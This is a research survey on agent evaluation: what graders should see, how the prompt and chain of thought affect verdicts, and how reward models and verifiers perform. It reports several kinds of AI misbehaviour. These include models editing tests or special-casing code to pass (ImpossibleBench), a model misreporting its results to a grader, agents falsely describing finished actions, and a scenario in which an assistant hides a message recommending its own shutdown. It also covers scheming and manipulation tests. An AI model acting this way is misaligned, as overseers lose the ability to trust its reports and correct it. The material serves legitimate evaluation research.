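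The second objection is that "a win is a win". If an agent succeeds in an unexpected way, it has shown a kind of capability, and evaluators can use separate tests for safety and reliability. Kirgis and colleagues answer that this confuses evaluation with deployment. A benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, so it matters whether the agent would still succeed after a small change in the scaffold or the environment.

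This is convincing for copied answers, since a customer's new bug has no published fix to copy. It is less convincing as a reply to the suggestion of separate tests, because an evaluator who worries about persuasion could write more tasks with pushy customers and keep grading the final database. Kirgis and colleagues also don't check whether the models that gave in to simulated customers give in to real ones.

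The third objection is that reading logs at scale requires AI judges and complicated rubrics, which have errors and cost money that could pay for more runs or tasks. Kirgis and colleagues reply that reading a log for one specific behaviour is much easier than completing a long task, so an unreliable agent can still be a competent judge. They also say that reading a few logs closely is worth more than additional runs.

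This is the weakest of the three answers, and the best evidence against it is in their own appendix. Their manual check confirmed only 23 of the 35 airline tasks that GPT-5 flagged as faulty, and 24 of the 33 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged. These figures may overstate the judges' accuracy, because the manual check came after the automated one and the judges' explanations could have influenced it. Human readers disagreed too, with Kirgis and colleagues and the Amazon team reaching different verdicts on nine of the 50 tasks. The claim about cost may be right, but they give no figures for it.

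A human who reads the record can also make the opposite mistake and believe a model that is lying. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming runs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that a grader had marked as cheating. The model's descriptions of its solutions sounded so honest that peralice at first blamed bugs in the grader. peralice then looked more closely and found that the numbers in the model's code differed from the ones it had reported, and that the grader had been right.

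A better reply to the third objection would build on Kirgis and colleagues' principle, stated elsewhere in the paper, that the standard of proof should depend on the purpose of the analysis. An evaluator looking for a rare disaster, such as a deleted database, can tolerate many false alarms because a person can check each one. The airline judges would have done well by this standard, since GPT-5 missed only two of the 25 faulty tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed one. But automatically removing every task that GPT-5 flagged would also have removed 12 sound tasks from the benchmark.

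## The view that the question asked should decide what the grader sees

Kirgis and colleagues let the standard of proof depend on what an analysis is for. A third view applies the same principle to what the grader sees. People use scores to support claims, such as "this assistant can prepare our fund reports" or "this model is safe to release". On this view, the evaluator should first state the claim, then show the grader whatever is needed to test it.

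The reasoning comes from validity theory, which researchers developed to work out what exam results can show. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies it to machine learning. Researchers specify the inference they want to draw, list the conditions that would make it sound, collect evidence on each condition, and weaken the inference where the evidence is poor. For the date-library bug, the claim that the patch works needs only good tests, but the claim that the model can debug also needs evidence that it didn't look up the fix.

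Some evaluators already work roughly this way. *Evo-Bench* (2026) draws tasks from several benchmarks and fixes what the judge sees for each. For short factual questions, the judge gets the question, a reference answer and the model's final answer. When the score covers safety as well as task completion, the judge gets every tool call the agent made.

### The object of measurement

Before choosing what to show the grader, the evaluator has to decide what the score should describe, which measurement theorists call the object of measurement. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) distinguish between measuring the model alone and measuring the model together with its scaffold. In this invented example, two models attempt the same tasks under two scaffolds.

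| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Model B | 58% | 66% | 62% |

A firm that wants a working product should buy model A in scaffold 1, but a researcher who wants to know which model is better should put B slightly ahead. Models average 3 points higher in scaffold 1 than they do overall, so A should get about 63% with it. A gets 70%, and the other 7 points come from a good match between A and that scaffold. The firm keeps those points for as long as it uses the product, so it should count them. The researcher should treat them as error because they disappear when A runs in a different scaffold.

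Hardy and colleagues express this with generalizability theory, a statistical method that splits the variation in scores by source. The reliability of a ranking is the variance that counts as signal divided by signal plus noise. For a ranking of models, it is

σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(match)/n + task noise],

where n is the number of scaffolds and "task noise" stands for the terms that shrink as the evaluator adds tasks. For a ranking of systems, σ²(match) moves into the signal, along with the variance between scaffolds:

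[σ²(model) + σ²(scaffold) + σ²(match)] / [the same sum + task noise].

Only adding scaffolds, not tasks, can reduce σ²(match)/n in the first formula. Accordingly, Hardy and colleagues find that current benchmarks rank systems far more reliably than they rank models. Reading one run more carefully doesn't fix this, because a grader can't tell from one run how the model would have done with other scaffolds.

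### This product does the job

Here the evaluation measures the system as the customer will use it. The grader needs to see the request, the finished work and any lasting changes to the customer's files or accounts. It should not see the brand, and it should ignore the agent's description of its own work.

Finley, Panavas and colleagues (2026) come close to this design in *DAYJOB*, a benchmark of 130 tasks from healthcare and finance. In one task, the agent must decide whether anything should stop an investment fund's first reports from going to the client. Someone has entered a share price as rand when the source price was in South African cents, so a position worth about $260,000 appears to be worth $26 million. Once the agent has finished, an AI judge opens the delivered files, recomputes values instead of trusting formulas, and cites the content behind each verdict. The judge can also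 read the agent's steps, but it doesn't count the agent's claims about a file in its final message as evidence.

The pass mark has to fit the claim too. Claude Opus 5.5, the leading model, passes 24.7% of healthcare attempts if it must meet every criterion and 62.4% if 90% of the criteria are enough. All criteria count equally, so an agent could find the share-price error but advise releasing the reports as soon as someone confirms the currency, and still pass at a 95% threshold. That threshold might be enough for a draft that an accountant will check, but a firm that plans to act on the memo without reading it should care about the 24.7% figure.

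*MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, hides even the source documents from its judge. The judge sees the model's brief and a rubric, so that the grade doesn't depend on the judge's own reading of the scenario. This is sensible when the rubric contains everything that matters, but it would work badly for the fund reports, where the judge may have to go back to the price files.

### This model is more capable than that one

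Blinding matters most for comparisons, because a small bias towards one side can reverse the result. The grader should see the work without the names of the model or scaffold. The same judge should also grade both sides under the same settings, as *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (2026), a study of AI-made slide decks for banking, recommends. If the systems differ in presentation, the study also recommends grading the text alone and checking whether longer documents get higher scores. Otherwise the grader could mistake a better slide template for better analysis.

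The evaluator also has to know whether the model worked out its answers or recalled them. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested this for agents that analyse scientific data by rerunning them without the data. The benchmark still awarded 77% of its credit. Agents often noticed that the data was missing but gave their original answer anyway, and outcome grading gives a recalled answer the same credit as a derived one. The agent that remembers the bug fix from training poses the same problem, which neither the patch nor the record could reveal. Changing the task can reveal it, because an agent that relies on the data should change its answer when the data changes.

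So the best arrangement for this claim probably combines a blinded grader, an auditor who searches the records for copying, and a second run with altered evidence.

### This model could do something dangerous

A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability is about the best performance anyone could get out of it, including people who try harder than the evaluator did. A failed run is therefore weak evidence of safety. The model may have refused, lacked a software package or failed on purpose, so the grader should see the whole record, along with the system prompt, the tools and the limits on time and tokens.

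Agents can also stop too early. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) used an AI model to read 1,097 summaries that agents wrote during long security tasks and flag definite judgments that something couldn't be done. Two of the researchers checked 50 of the annotations and rated 92% of them correct on average. An agent's judgment that a goal is impossible may be right, but the evaluator shouldn't treat it as the model's limit before trying again with better elicitation.

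The argument that "a win is a win" is stronger here than for ordinary benchmarks, because an attacker doesn't care whether the model invented a method or found it online. But a run that succeeded by reading the evaluation's own answer key is no evidence of whether the model could carry out an attack, so the grader needs the record for successes as well as failures. There is little reason to hide anything about the elicitation from graders, though it might still be wise to keep them from knowing which verdict would delay a release.

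### This model tends to misbehave

A tendency is what the model does in realistic conditions when it could have done otherwise. To judge it, the grader needs to see the instructions the model received, its actions and the environment's responses. A model can break a rule and still produce a good final result, and a harmless result may only mean that the model was too incompetent to cause harm.

*V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, uses "capability twins" to distinguish safe behavior from incompetence. Each of its 212 risky tasks has a twin with the same workflow but no trap. In one pair, a failing check blocks a code merge in the risky version, but the check passes in the twin. One measure counts a risky task only if the same model and scaffold completed the twin in all four runs, so a model can't look safe just because it can't do the work. Verified harm overrides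 any later refusal, and a run with missing evidence earns no credit for safety.

The grader shouldn't know the model's name, since a reputation for safety could affect the verdict. Whether the grader should see the model's reasoning is a harder question that depends on experiments.

"Tends to misbehave" is also too vague to test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared models across four scaffolds and four benchmarks, and about 59% of the random variation came from models doing relatively well on one benchmark and relatively badly on another. It covered only five models, so the exact share is unreliable, but the result still supports the advice in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) to limit a safety claim to the behaviour the evaluator has shown the benchmark can measure.

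### Microsoft's Universal Verifier

Evaluators often want to make several claims from the same runs. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical compromise for agents that use websites, called the Universal Verifier. It receives the user's request, the screenshots, the log of actions and the final answer, but doesn't use all of them at every stage.

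1. A model writes a rubric from the request alone. In an early version, one model call wrote the rubric and scored the run, and it produced criteria to suit what the agent had done.
2. The verifier rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and keeps the best few per criterion, so that a decisive image doesn't get lost among dozens of others.
3. It scores the criteria from the agent's text and actions alone, then again with the screenshots. If the agent's claims and the screenshots conflict, the screenshots win. One agent reported a 6.2% improvement from a scientific paper whose abstract, visible on the screen, gave 2.8%.
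4. A separate pass looks for side effects. An agent that had only to compare shipping costs for a sensor also put the sensor in the shopping cart.
5. Finally, the verifier decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and locates the steps at which the run went wrong.

The process score is the number of points earned divided by the number available, counting only the criteria that turned out to apply. The outcome is pass or fail. An agent that finds the right product, is blocked by a login wall and reports the problem gets full marks for process but fails on outcome. A developer who wants to improve the agent can use the process score, while a customer would care about the outcome.

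Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier with two earlier AI judges. WebVoyager's judge sees the screenshots and the final answer but not the action log. WebJudge sees the action log and selected screenshots but not the final answer. The table shows how well they agree with human verdicts on outcomes, measured by Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| | Universal Verifier | WebJudge | WebVoyager |
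|---|---|---|---|
| κ, 140 runs labelled in-house | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| κ, 106 runs labelled by outside annotators | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| False-positive rate, in-house set | 1% | 22% | 45% |
| False-positive rate, outside set | 8% | 40% | 60% |

Some of this gap comes from the Universal Verifier's newer model, GPT-5.2. When Rosset and colleagues gave the other two judges the same model, WebVoyager's false-positive rate fell to 10% on the in-house set and 28% on the outside set, and WebJudge's fell to 7% and 26%. But on the in-house set, WebVoyager rejected 44% of the real successes and WebJudge rejected 57%, compared with 32% for the Universal Verifier. So the Universal Verifier's design also seems to help.

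Rosset and colleagues also conclude that the verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other, which is too generous. The outside annotators first judged each run unaided, then saw the verifier's verdict and reasoning and could change their minds. The κ of 0.58 uses their final labels. Against the unaided labels, κ was 0.39, well below the 0.57 between two human annotators. The in-house set has a different weakness because the team used it to develop the verifier.

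The annotators may not simply have deferred to the machine. Of the 34 outcome verdicts they changed, 31 went from success to failure, and some of these were real corrections. One annotator had been misled by an agent's methodical search for the cheapest suitable Porsche. The agent set every filter correctly, and the annotator passed it without noticing a cheaper car still visible in the results.

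The verifier also fails about 31% of the real successes in both sets. A firm choosing a product may accept that in exchange for few false passes. But it would be a serious flaw in a dangerous-capability evaluation, because every missed success makes the model look safer than it is.

### Graders that collect their own evidence

Screenshots show only what the agent displayed, so if it saves a spreadsheet and closes it, the log may contain no evidence of what the file holds. The agent's own account is a poor substitute, even without any intent to deceive. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, describe an agent that clicked "Send" on an empty LinkedIn note after writing that it had already typed the message. Another placed the right order on a freelancing site, then kept going and placed an extra one. Their grader reads the site's database and audit log and never the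 transcript.

Sahu and Pandey had another reason to do this. They used an AI verifier to choose training examples and supply the correct actions, so grading with the same verifier would mostly have measured how well the agent had learned to copy it. The independent database check showed that the trained agent completed the LinkedIn task in 8 of 20 attempts, compared with none of 15 before training.

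Someone has to write a database check for each task. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces VAGEN, in which the grader is an agent with access to the computer. A model first summarises what appeared on the screen and what the agent being graded did, leaving out that agent's plans. The grader then looks at the summary and the last screenshot. If it can't decide from these, it opens earlier screenshots, and if it is still unsure, it runs commands, inspects files or clicks through the applications.

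Cui and colleagues tested this on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, using people's verdicts as the standard. VAGEN correctly judged 92.9% of runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 84.7% for a judge that read the full action history and the last 15 screenshots, and 87.3% for an earlier method that relied mainly on probing. All three used the same underlying model. Removing VAGEN's tools for interacting with the environment lowered its agreement with OSWorld's test scripts from 83.1% to 78.5%. Discarding the agent's plans had a much smaller effect, adding 0.3 points for Claude and 2.2 for a weaker agent.

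The grader needs a way to find the relevant evidence. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between a Judge, which decides what to check and when to stop, and a Probe, which operates the computer. If every slide in a presentation needs notes, the Judge can have the Probe look for one slide without them instead of comparing the whole deck. Wang and colleagues trained the Judge by rewarding it for reaching correct verdicts and using probes sparingly. On OSWorld, the trained Judge's verdicts matched those of the test scripts on 74.09% of runs without probing and 82.00% with up to two rounds of probing.

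These gains don't carry over equally to other settings. Agreement was only 62.75% on a set of web tasks that the Judge hadn't been trained on. VAGEN's method reached just 65.34% on OSWorld when Wang and colleagues ran it with a small model, so much of its success probably depends on a strong one. Cui and colleagues also found that the test scripts rejected some good runs, which is why VAGEN scored almost ten points higher when checked against people's judgments than against the scripts.

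Unlike reading a log, probing also changes the environment, because the grader clicks around in it. Wang and colleagues warn that replaying the agent's actions may not restore the original state. They therefore allow only one verification attempt per finished run during training, and instruct the Probe not to complete or repair the agent's work. When Cui and colleagues want several verdicts on one run, they avoid the problem by forbidding the grader to alter files or settings that matter to the verdict.

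### Picking the rule after seeing the result

One objection to this view is that it gives evaluators too much freedom. If the claim determines what the grader sees, someone with a disappointing score can change the claim. The difference in scores can be large. Rosset and colleagues regraded 594 runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent, on the WebVoyager benchmark. The benchmark's own judge gave it a success rate of 74.6%, while the Universal Verifier gave it 49.0% for process and 37.9% for outcome. An advertisement for the model would probably use the highest figure.

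Supporters of the view can reply that evaluators should fix the rule in advance. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends setting evidence standards before testing where feasible. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked its entire evaluation specification in a version-controlled file before any data were generated, so that later changes would be visible. MA-Bench likewise froze its judge before grading began.

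This reply is good but incomplete. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* acknowledges that researchers often need several rounds to state precisely what they want to infer, so they have to run a pilot study before they commit. An evaluator can also secretly test existing models, see which rule gives the best result, and then "preregister" that rule.

In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a safeguard against researchers who use a model to label data and adjust its set-up until they get the result they want. The researcher commits to a set-up, then runs it on the first eligible model released afterwards. They tested this on two tasks with no real effect to find. The false result failed to carry over to the next model in 17 of 23 cases on one task and 32 of 44 on the other, and in 6 of 7 cases when they preregistered the experiment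 themselves. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

The 32 of 44 is less impressive than it looks. That task had 100 items, and a result counted as false if the model chose the desired answer at least 53% of the time. Random guessing would reach that mark about 31% of the time, so around 69% of lucky results would fail on a second try by chance alone. The protocol is still useful because it forces a replication, but a set-up that really biases AI judges might pass it more often. The protocol also wouldn't restrain a developer who can test a model before release.

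No rule fixed in advance will cover every way of cheating. When a model cheats in a way the rule doesn't cover, the evaluator can publish the original score beside the revised one, as METR did with its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* suggests asking whether the same decision would be justified under each credible reading of the evidence. If a regulator would treat a model with a time horizon of 11 hours the same as one with a horizon of 270 hours, the choice of rule hardly matters. Otherwise, METR has to defend its rule or run the tasks again.

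## When the grade depends on the prompt the model was given

An evaluator who fixes a grading rule in advance has to decide whether the grader will read the prompt. This often makes no difference, because a correct sum is correct however someone asked for it, but it matters when the same output can be good work under one prompt and misconduct under another.

### One edit to a test file

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) turns ordinary coding tasks into impossible ones by making the tests contradict the task description. In one task, the agent must count the numbers in a range that are divisible by k and have as many even digits as odd ones. For k = 3 and the range 10 to 20, the correct answer is two (12 and 18), but the altered test requires three, so correct code fails it.

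Suppose an agent writes correct code, then changes a value in the test file from 3 back to 2. All the tests now pass, but the right grade depends on the user's instructions.

- If the user said to fix any test that contradicts the description, the edit is obedience.
- If the user said not to touch the tests, it is a violation, even though the test is now right.
- If the user said nothing about the tests, it is a judgement call. The grader might ask whether the description clearly settles the answer, and whether the agent told the user about the edit.

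The final files are identical in all three cases, so a grader who is scoring only whether the code is correct can ignore the instructions and give the agent full marks each time. But the grader has to read the instructions if the score is meant to show whether a firm can trust the agent with its code.

ImpossibleBench forbids editing the tests and counts every pass as cheating, since no honest solution can pass. Zhong and colleagues tried four wordings of the prompt on tasks whose tests require two different answers to the same question. The loosest prompt told the agent to follow the description and pass all the tests, though it can't do both. An agent that writes special code to pass the tests is then following one instruction by breaking the other. The strictest prompt told the agent to stop and explain any flawed tests instead of tailoring its code to them, so an agent that writes the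 same special code is simply disobeying the prompt.

GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time under the loosest prompt, but only 1% and 33% of the time, respectively, under the strictest. The high rates didn't depend on the impossible demand to pass the tests, since both models still cheated more than 85% of the time under another prompt that dropped it.

The four prompts made no statistically significant difference to scores on the original, solvable tasks. A team that chose its prompt by comparing ordinary benchmark scores could therefore unknowingly pick one that encourages cheating. The wording affected cheating less on harder tasks drawn from SWE-bench, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 66%.

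### Showing the task and hiding the help

Some parts of a prompt define the task, such as instructions, permissions and constraints. Call these t. Other parts only raise performance, such as worked examples, encouragement and advice on how to reason. Call these e. If y is what the model does and g(y, t) is the grade it deserves, the expected score is

Σ P(y | t, e) × g(y, t),

summed over everything the model might do. The help in e changes how likely each y is but not what grade it deserves, whereas t can change both. This suggests showing the grader t and hiding e. GDPval's graders worked this way when they compared files without knowing which prompt had told GPT-5 to check its work.

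There is good evidence that hiding t does harm. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) used IFEval, a benchmark of instructions whose requirements a program can check. They removed every requirement on format, length, keywords and the like from the request, showed an AI judge the remaining request and a model's response, and had the model revise the response to fix the judge's complaints. The share of requirements met fell by 8 points, whereas it rose by 5.9 points when the model revised without any feedback. When the judge saw only the response, the share fell by 12 points. This part of the study was exploratory, but two repeats gave nearly the same result.

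Showing the judge the task can also backfire if the judge lacks the evidence to assess the answer. In another of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, a judge with no source text wrongly flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer, and 54% when it also saw the question. They suspect that the question led the judge to compare the answer with its own guess, though the judge's instructions also differed in wording.

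The evidence for hiding e is less direct. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a finding that AI judges shown a previous score move their own scores towards it, even when told to disregard it. If the same is true of a prompt that sounds thorough, the evaluator should leave it out instead of asking the judge to ignore it. But the paper also cites a study in which judges often ignored a wrong reference answer, so the effect probably depends on the kind of information the judge is shown.

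The division between t and e gets harder in a few common cases.

**Hints.** The tip about date bugs in the earlier example doesn't change which patch is correct, so it belongs in e, and a grader of patches shouldn't see it. If the score is meant to describe debugging skill, the evaluator should report it as a score with a tip, and rerun the task without one. (Worked examples that contain the test answers are a form of leakage.)

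Some role-play prompts, such as "You are an expert programmer", just encourage the model, but others change what the user is asking for, such as "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor", from *Inoculation Adapters* (2026). If a model given the second prompt answers a medical question harmfully, a grader who sees only the question and reply would call the reply dangerous, while one who also sees the role would call it obedient. Both would be right, and a safety evaluator may want both verdicts.

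**Goals in the system prompt.** Suppose an assistant selects workplace messages for a chief executive, and its system prompt gives it the goal of expanding the company's use of AI. It hides a message that recommends shutting the assistant down. The grader should see the goal because it is part of the task, but the rubric should state that the goal does not permit hiding messages. Otherwise, a lenient judge may treat the goal as an excuse.

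Goals and prohibitions both define the task and change how the model behaves. The workable rule is to show the grader any text that could change the verdict on some output, even if that text also affects performance. This rule is easiest to apply while writing the prompt, when the evaluator can put that text in one field and text that only affects performance in another. Inspect's default roughly approximates the rule by giving the judge the question from the dataset instead of the scaffold's version. The default fails when the scaffold adds a permission or a constraint, because the judge doesn't see it.

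### When the prompt urges the misbehaviour

In evaluations of misbehaviour, a prompt that asks for the behaviour changes what the result shows. A model that deceives when told to has shown that it can deceive and will follow such an instruction. Deceiving without being told to is evidence of a tendency to deceive. *SchemeArena* (2026), a test of whether agents covertly work against the people they serve, likewise treats voluntary scheming as propensity and scheming with guidance as capability.

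*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro under two system prompts. Over 10,000 people took part, and most discussed public policy, finance or health with the model. Both prompts gave the model a covert goal. The first also told it to use particular manipulative techniques, while the second told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. If the model made the same false claim under each prompt, a grader would have to say it was following instructions in the first case and breaking them in the second.

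Akbulut and colleagues use the second condition to measure the model's more intrinsic propensity to manipulate. That description is a little generous, since the model still had a hidden goal and instructions to argue for one side. Ordinary conversations with no covert goal would give a better estimate of what the model does unprompted.

Confessions raise the same problem. *Truthgate* (2026) ran three Claude 5.5 models on tasks from ImpossibleBench. When the models cheated of their own accord, they always wrote code that treated the tests as special cases. They disclosed every cheat when asked about it, but almost none when not asked. A grader who reads an honest admission without seeing the question that prompted it would badly overrate the model's openness.

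Researchers can avoid asking the grader to weigh the prompt at all. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, gave their AI judges narrow factual questions, such as whether the model had suppressed a particular message. A judge can answer that without deciding whether the prompt excuses it. The researchers then varied 12 features of the situation independently, across 23 models and 11 simulated settings, and fitted the equation

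log-odds of misbehaviour = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂),

where each F is a feature and each c is its estimated effect. Doubling the odds takes a rate from about 1% to 2%, or from 33% to 50%. Some of the largest effects came from giving the model a goal, telling it not to act in ways people would disapprove of, and telling it to act independently or to consult people. A misbehaviour rate reported without its prompt therefore tells the reader very little.

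Researchers using this method also have to account for prompts that were tuned to produce misbehaviour. The first versions of Järviniemi and colleagues' tests typically produced none, so they changed the tests until some appeared. They warn that this can lead to circular analysis. If researchers adjust a scenario until a model misbehaves under threat, then remove the threat, the rate of misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat had no effect, because they selected the scenario for its high rate with the threat present. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this risk by testing their adjustments on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models.

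### Whether reward models use the prompt

Showing a grader the prompt helps only if the grader uses it. Much of the evidence on whether graders do comes from reward models, which developers train to score responses and then use to train other models or pick the best of several answers.

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave reward models solutions to maths problems, with the problem intact, removed or swapped for another. In one test, a small Llama model wrote eight solutions to each problem and a reward model chose one. The table shows the average percentage of correct choices across four benchmarks, for a reward model trained on final outcomes and one trained on individual steps.

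| What the reward model saw | Outcome-trained | Step-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no selection) | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Problem and solution | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Solution only | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| Wrong problem and solution | 24.0 | 23.2 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that removing the problem matters little and that reward models mostly check whether a solution is internally consistent. The first claim is too strong for these results, since the outcome-trained model lost almost 30% of its benefit without the problem. When a stronger maths model wrote 16 solutions, the loss was only 0.4 points, but selection added only about 2 points even with the problem included. Substituting the wrong problem eliminated the benefit for both models in the table, which couldn't happen if their scores didn't depend on the prompt. A likely explanation is that a worked solution repeats much of the problem, so a reward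 model can judge it without the original but judges it poorly when given a contradictory one.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, explain why training might teach a reward model to neglect the prompt. They split the reward for response y to prompt x into two parts,

r(x, y) = r₁(x, y) + r₂(y),

where r₂ depends on the response alone. Training usually rewards the model for widening the gap between a preferred response and a rejected one. Because the data rarely contain the same pair of responses under two prompts, the model can widen the gap by learning which response looks better in general. When Mao and colleagues replaced the prompts for a reward model with unrelated ones, the gaps stayed centred on their original values.

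In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) scored each response under its own prompt and four random ones. For five reward models of about 8 billion parameters, 88% to 99% of responses scored highest under their own prompt, compared with 20% expected by chance.

Both results can be true. Suppose a reward model scores a good answer 5 and a poor one 3, and an unrelated prompt lowers the scores to 2 and 0. Both scores depend on the prompt, but the gap between them is still 2. The edited test is also much harder than recognizing an off-topic answer, because every response is on topic and one instruction decides which is better.

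*Omni-Reward* (2025) comes closer to that case. It compared AI judges' accuracy on items where the stated criteria agreed with the judge's own preference and on items where they conflicted. On the conflicting items, accuracy fell by an average of 26.32% for GPT-4o-mini and 18.50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those items may also have been harder, and both judges are old models. Still, an evaluator who relies on a judge to account for an unusual permission should first test that judge on pairs of runs in which only the permission differs.

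### Training under a prompt that permits the act

When developers train a model on grades, the prompt also affects what the model learns. Two research teams showed this in 2025 with a technique called inoculation prompting. If a flawed grader rewards code that handles the tests as special cases, a model trained on ordinary requests will learn to write such code. With inoculation prompting, the developer explicitly asks for special-casing in the training prompts, then removes that instruction when people use the model. The grader rewards the same outputs, but the model learns to associate them with the instruction.

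Wichers and colleagues' *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) includes a simple theory of why this works. Suppose a model special-cases 10% of the time on ordinary requests and 80% of the time when asked to, and that training pushes the rate to 100% under whichever prompt it uses. Training on ordinary requests raises the rate by 90 points. Training with the instruction raises the rate under that instruction by only 20 points. If all of that increase carries over to ordinary requests, the rate there ends at 30%, and if half carries over, it ends at 20%. The theory predicts that instructions that elicit the behaviour more strongly protect better, and the experimental results matched this prediction.

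*Inoculation Adapters*, a later paper, reports that such instructions often fail to elicit the unwanted behaviour, perhaps because the model refuses. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that other researchers found the instructions only partly protect against reward hacking in reinforcement learning, and traced part of the effect to using any fixed prompt during training. So the permission itself may matter less than the theory implies.

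An inoculated model can also look safer than it is. Tan and colleagues' *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained models on insecure code under a system prompt that called the model malicious and evil. Training on insecure code can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations, but these models rarely did so when tested with no system prompt. The system prompt "You are evil" easily brought the behaviour back, and "You write insecure code" and even "You write secure code" did so to some degree. An evaluator who tested these models only without a system prompt would have missed this behaviour, even if the grader had read the whole record.

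## Whether seeing the model's reasoning makes graders more accurate

A grader usually needs the prompt to identify the task, but it can often judge an answer without the chain of thought. An ideal grader could only gain from reading the reasoning, because it could ignore anything unhelpful. A real grader might spot a mistake in the reasoning that it would have missed in the answer, but a plausible explanation might also make a wrong answer more convincing.

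### Ten AI judges, with and without the reasoning

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested this in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, using questions with known answers. Three Qwen3 models (with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1 each wrote a chain of thought followed by an answer. The test used 500 questions from each of four datasets: Natural Questions (single facts), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts), GSM8K (grade-school maths) and MATH500 (competition maths).

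Ten AI judges then assessed the answers, once without the chain of thought and once with it. A judge had to reply "certain" if it was sure the answer was right and "uncertain" otherwise, without first writing any reasoning of its own. Tu and colleagues count "certain" as a pass. They had another model determine which answers were right by comparing them with the reference answers.

On Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B got only 23.2% of its answers right. When it served as one of the judges of those answers, seeing the reasoning raised the share it marked correct from 57.8% to 88.0% and cut its agreement with the truth from 58.2% to 33.2%. With the same reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5's agreement with the truth rose from 75.8% to 84.0%.

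The paper's "overconfidence" figures give the wrong answers that a judge accepted as a share of all answers, so they understate how often it accepts a wrong answer. Qwen3-8B's figure with the reasoning is 65.8%, but only 76.8% of the answers were wrong, so it accepted 65.8 ÷ 76.8 = 86% of the wrong ones. The table converts both kinds of error in this way. Each cell gives the figure for the answer alone, then the figure for the answer with the reasoning.

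| Judge | Agreement with the truth | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2% → 33.2% | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.0% → 36.4% | 50% → 81% | 16% → 6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.4% → 36.8% | 75% → 80% | 5% → 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.6% → 28.4% | 77% → 92% | 10% → 3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.0% → 41.4% | 58% → 74% | 6% → 6% |
| GLM-4-32B | 52.0% → 35.8% | 61% → 83% | 3% → 1% |
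| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 79.4% → 52.8% | 19% → 57% | 25% → 15% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% → 74.0% | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4% → 76.2% | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% → 84.0% | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

Tu and colleagues class the first seven judges as weak, and all seven accepted more wrong answers after reading the reasoning. The three strong judges rejected more wrong answers after reading it, but also more right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 9% of the right answers without the reasoning and 44% with it.

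The agreement figures obscure this drawback because most of the answers were wrong. A judge that always replied "uncertain" would have agreed with the truth 76.8% of the time, slightly more often than Claude did without the reasoning. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of right answers a judge accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects, so a judge that always gives the same verdict scores 50%. Claude's balanced accuracy fell from 81% to 74% when it saw the reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the only one of the ten judges that improved, from 73% to 76%.

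Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can partly use reasoning as evidence, but that conclusion depends heavily on the measure used. An evaluator who worries much more about false passes than false failures could still reasonably prefer the verdicts Claude gives when it sees the reasoning.

The imbalance is reversed on GSM8K, where 94% of the answers were right. When Qwen3-8B saw the reasoning, it accepted nearly everything, including 26 of the 30 wrong answers, up from 12. This raised its agreement from 75.2% to 94.6%, even though it caught fewer wrong answers.

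To remove the imbalance, Tu and colleagues paired 70 right answers from MATH500 with 70 wrong ones. Reading the reasoning lowered agreement for five of the six judges they tested on this set. Qwen3-14B accepted 24 of the 70 wrong answers without the reasoning and 61 with it. Agreement rose only for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weak judges, from 52.9% to 63.6%.

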